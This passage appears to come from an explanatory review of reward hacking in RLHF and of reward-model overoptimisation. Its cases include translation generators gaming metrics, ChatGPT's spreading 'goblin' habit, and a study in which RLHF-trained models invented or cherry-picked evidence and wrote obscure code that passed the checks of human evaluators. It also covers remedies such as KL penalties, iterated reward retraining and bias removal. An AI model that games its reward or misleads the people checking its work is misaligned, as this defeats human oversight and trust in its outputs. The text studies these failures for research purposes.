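Ye, Fu and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Translation with Thought* (2026), where they trained language models to reason before translating. When they rewarded only COMET or a related metric, BLEU fell rapidly as the model produced vague paraphrases or copied source words. Training became stable once they added BLEU to the reward.

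### Causes that real tasks leave entangled

Experiments on real tasks show that gaming can arise from professional annotations and established metrics, in models thousands of times larger than the Sudoku generators. They also produce failures that a puzzle designer would be unlikely to plant, such as the hotel review or the translation written twice. But researchers have to infer the cause of a strange output, and several causes usually fit.

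To test their explanation for the ellipses, Pang and colleagues could have removed the suspected correlation from the reward dataset and retrained with everything else unchanged. They could also have divided the reward by the number of tokens to see whether the ellipses were just padding. The corresponding test for BLEURT would be to add long, repetitive translations with low ratings to its training data. They report none of these runs. Repeated training on the same annotations also resulted in models favouring different words, which suggests that chance in training matters, not only the correlations in the data.

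Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test, because they changed one part of the reward at a time and found that particular faults decreased. Their results show which checks work, but not how the metric developed its weaknesses.

The loss of quality is also harder to measure here than with Sudoku, because a Sudoku grid is either valid or not, whereas BLEU also falls when a translation uses good words that differ from the reference. Pang and colleagues quote enough nonsensical output to leave little doubt that some translations got worse, but they report no human ratings that would show how many did, or by how much.

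## The proposed remedies, and what RLHF has shown since

Pang and colleagues trained each generator for one narrow task, and the largest had 406 million parameters. RLHF applies much the same procedure to general-purpose language models, often with billions of parameters.

The human judgments take a different form, though. Annotators usually pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model assumes that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability

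1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Training therefore determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a single score has no meaning on its own, unlike the estimated probabilities in the Sudoku experiments. The tasks are also more open-ended. Two good answers to a request for advice may have little in common, so neither a short program nor a reference text can show whether a higher score means a better answer. For this reason, several of the studies below use a second, larger reward model in place of human judgment.

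### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the closest case in a deployed product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often, mostly in metaphors. This usage increased with later models, and OpenAI eventually traced it to an optional personality called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

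The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs for the same problem with and without creature words, and found that this reward was higher for the outputs with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Developers also reuse model outputs as examples for later imitation training, which can reinforce a habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in these examples for GPT-5.5.

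This looks like a naturally occurring spurious correlation, in which creature words accompanied a playful style and came to be rewarded in their own right. It is much milder than the translator's ellipses, since an unnecessary mention of a goblin rarely makes an answer wrong. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from human annotations. The spread to other settings is new, because each of the paper's generators had only one task and could not carry a habit over to another.

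OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against such words to Codex, its coding tool.

### Staying close to the starting model

Pang and colleagues discuss many remedies but test only one, varying the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the generator close to its starting model, so that it rarely produces the unfamiliar texts that a reward model overrates. Mixing in imitation updates serves the same purpose.

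Pang and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The starting model may be poor, either because there are few reference texts to imitate, as with AgreeSum, or because imitation itself favours repetitive or very short translations. That could explain why a larger β did not stop the repetition in the BLEURT experiment. Developers also need another measure of quality to choose β, because they can't trust the learned reward.

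Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a generator moves away from its starting model. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human annotators, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. During reinforcement learning, the true score (the large model's) followed the formula

d · (a − b · log d),

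where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score first rises and then falls. By this formula, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, whatever the constants.

A KL penalty did not improve this curve. Generators at the same divergence had the same true score with or without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. This can still prevent a collapse, but developers have to know the true score to stop at the right point. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

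They also found that generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and had about the same gap between learned and true scores. So in this setting, the larger generator didn't game the reward more, unlike the more capable agents in the traffic simulations mentioned earlier.

More recent work suggests that the true reward depends on how the generator moves away from the original reference model, as well as how far. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a method that periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current generator. In theory, k such stages should lead to the same generator as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. The learned reward was about the same in both cases, but the true reward was significantly higher when the reference model was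 periodically replaced.

The KL penalty can give no protection when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose training moves a small share ε of the probability onto outputs that the starting model produces with a much smaller probability q. The KL divergence rises by roughly ε · log(ε/q), while the average reward rises by about ε times the score of those outputs. With heavy-tailed errors, some outputs score so high that the gain in reward far exceeds the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the learned reward can then grow without limit while the true quality stays at its starting level.

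This may not be a problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues measured several and found errors consistent with light tails, for which the penalty can work. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, and its experiments use artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Neither result covers the unfamiliar outputs that a generator may produce late in training.

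The penalty can also fail in a more ordinary way. At the optimum, outputs with equal scores keep the ratio they had in the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that the penalty therefore helps only if the starting model's mix of good and bad outputs is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, training alone was already making the exploit rarer among the outputs that earned reward. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

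Pang and colleagues also suggest learning from demonstrations without sampling from the generator during training, so that it has fewer chances to come across the reward's errors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has since become common for language models, also avoids online sampling. It trains the generator directly on annotators' comparisons, with no separate reward model. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

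### Retraining the reward model

All these methods leave the reward model's errors in place. To correct them, developers have to train the reward model on the kind of text the generator has learned to produce.

Among other remedies, the paper suggests a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's texts from reference texts. Developers would update the two in turn and reward the generator for texts the discriminator can't distinguish from references. Pang and colleagues expected this to remove only easily recognisable failures, because training text generators against a discriminator is difficult.

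RIVAL, the subtitle-translation method of Li and colleagues, works much like this. GPT-4o supplies the strong translations, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B supplies the weak ones. The reward model learns to score the strong translations higher, and Qwen2.5-7B then trains on that reward. In each later round, Li and colleagues retrain the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B's latest translations and some from earlier rounds, without new human labels.

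The first reward model was very accurate, but training on it, even with a KL penalty, worked less well than imitating GPT-4o's translations. The generator learned to add content to its translations that was not in the original text. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating and the score from COMETKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference translation.

| Training | GPT-4o rating | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
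| None (original model) | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Imitation | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| Fixed reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| One round of retraining | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Two rounds of retraining | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Retraining once clearly helped. The effect of the second round is harder to judge, because GPT-4o's rating fell while the COMETKiwi score rose slightly. GPT-4o's ratings are also questionable, since it wrote the translations the generator was trained to match and rated its own translations 4.00. The original model and the one trained on the fixed reward have identical published scores for completeness, coherence and style. This may be a copying error, so the small difference between the two models is uncertain.

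A reward model trained this way can use anything that separates GPT-4o's translations from the generator's, including features unrelated to quality. On a standard English-to-Chinese benchmark, BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14 over two rounds of retraining, although COMETKiwi rose. When Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, BLEU rose from 34.76 to 39.39 and COMETKiwi also improved.

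The more direct approach is to ask people to judge the generator's latest outputs. Bad texts with high scores then enter the reward dataset with the correct labels. Pang and colleagues call this effective but worry about the cost, since translation needs bilingual or professional annotators in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the approach over four rounds, again with a large reward model instead of people. The generator had 410 million parameters, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence.

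Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Some of that gain must come from the extra data. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first one, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Improvements faded after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original model was safest. Generators that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when Wolf and colleagues continued training them, so a better reward model may not repair a generator once it has overoptimised.

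### When the annotators are wrong

The simulated annotator in that experiment never tires and its judgment defines the true score, so the experiment can't show what happens when human annotators make mistakes. Pang and colleagues warn that human annotators may not be representative, and that earlier research had found that RLHF can amplify one-sided political views. They mention written principles as a possible fix, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a language model judges outputs against a list of rules. But those judgments are used to train a reward model, and the generator can still exploit the reward model's errors.

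The other problem is that a generator might learn to fool its evaluators. Researchers had discussed this for robots, but Pang and colleagues wrote that the equivalent in text generation was unclear. He He, one of the paper's authors, later co-wrote a study that gave an answer, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program.

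After RLHF, people approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but the models were correct hardly more often. In one of the two question-answering setups, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. For programs, the same rate rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

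In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the setup caused much of this. The reward model judged answers without seeing the story, so it could reward plausible-sounding arguments but not check them. The answering model saw so little of each story that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what it saw. According to the critique, the criticized paper's first author replied that judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either.

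Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the gaming disappeared. With the new model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

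The critique does not affect the human results for the original models, because those evaluators could read the story and still accepted more wrong answers. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect, because the reward model lacked information it needed, as MetricX did in the translation experiments. Still, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another experiment. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, but empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims also became more common.

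More annotation can't correct this kind of error if the annotators don't notice it. They would need more time, better tools or more information about the task.

### Removing one bias at a time

Developers who know about a particular bias can try to remove it from the reward. After the translation models overused ellipses, "conduct" and "in accordance with" in different runs, Pang and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that suppressing some tokens would only lead the model to overuse others or find features that are harder to recognise.

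In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on answer length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

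Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from one bias to another, because reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers as well as long ones. A simpler explanation would be that hedges take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief might drop them even if its reward model did not score confident answers higher. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. In either case, fixing the length problem made the answers worse in a way that measuring length would not reveal.

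Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed dataset would not reveal whether the correction works. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting model. The correction succeeds in one case. In another, it improves the outputs but strengthens another bias. In the third, it strengthens another bias without improving the outputs, and in the fourth, it removes too much. Any score calculated from the test data would be the same in all four cases, even if it used the true reward of every example. This extends Pang et al.'s point about held-out accuracy to attempts to repair the reward model.

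Developers can check whether a corrected reward has removed a bias or replaced it with another by training a generator on that reward and measuring the generator's true quality and several other biases. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases and found that none reported all of this. Twelve showed that the generator's outputs had improved, but did not track enough other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

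Some newer methods change what the model learns from the annotations. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features by adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in such a feature and choosing the winner of each pair at random.

Most such methods require developers to name the bias in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tries to avoid this requirement by splitting the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only one part determines the score, and training removes information about the reward from the other. The resulting reward models were less sensitive to length and flattery, and language models trained on them performed better. But researchers already knew to look for length and flattery, so these tests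 can't show how well the method handles an unknown bias.
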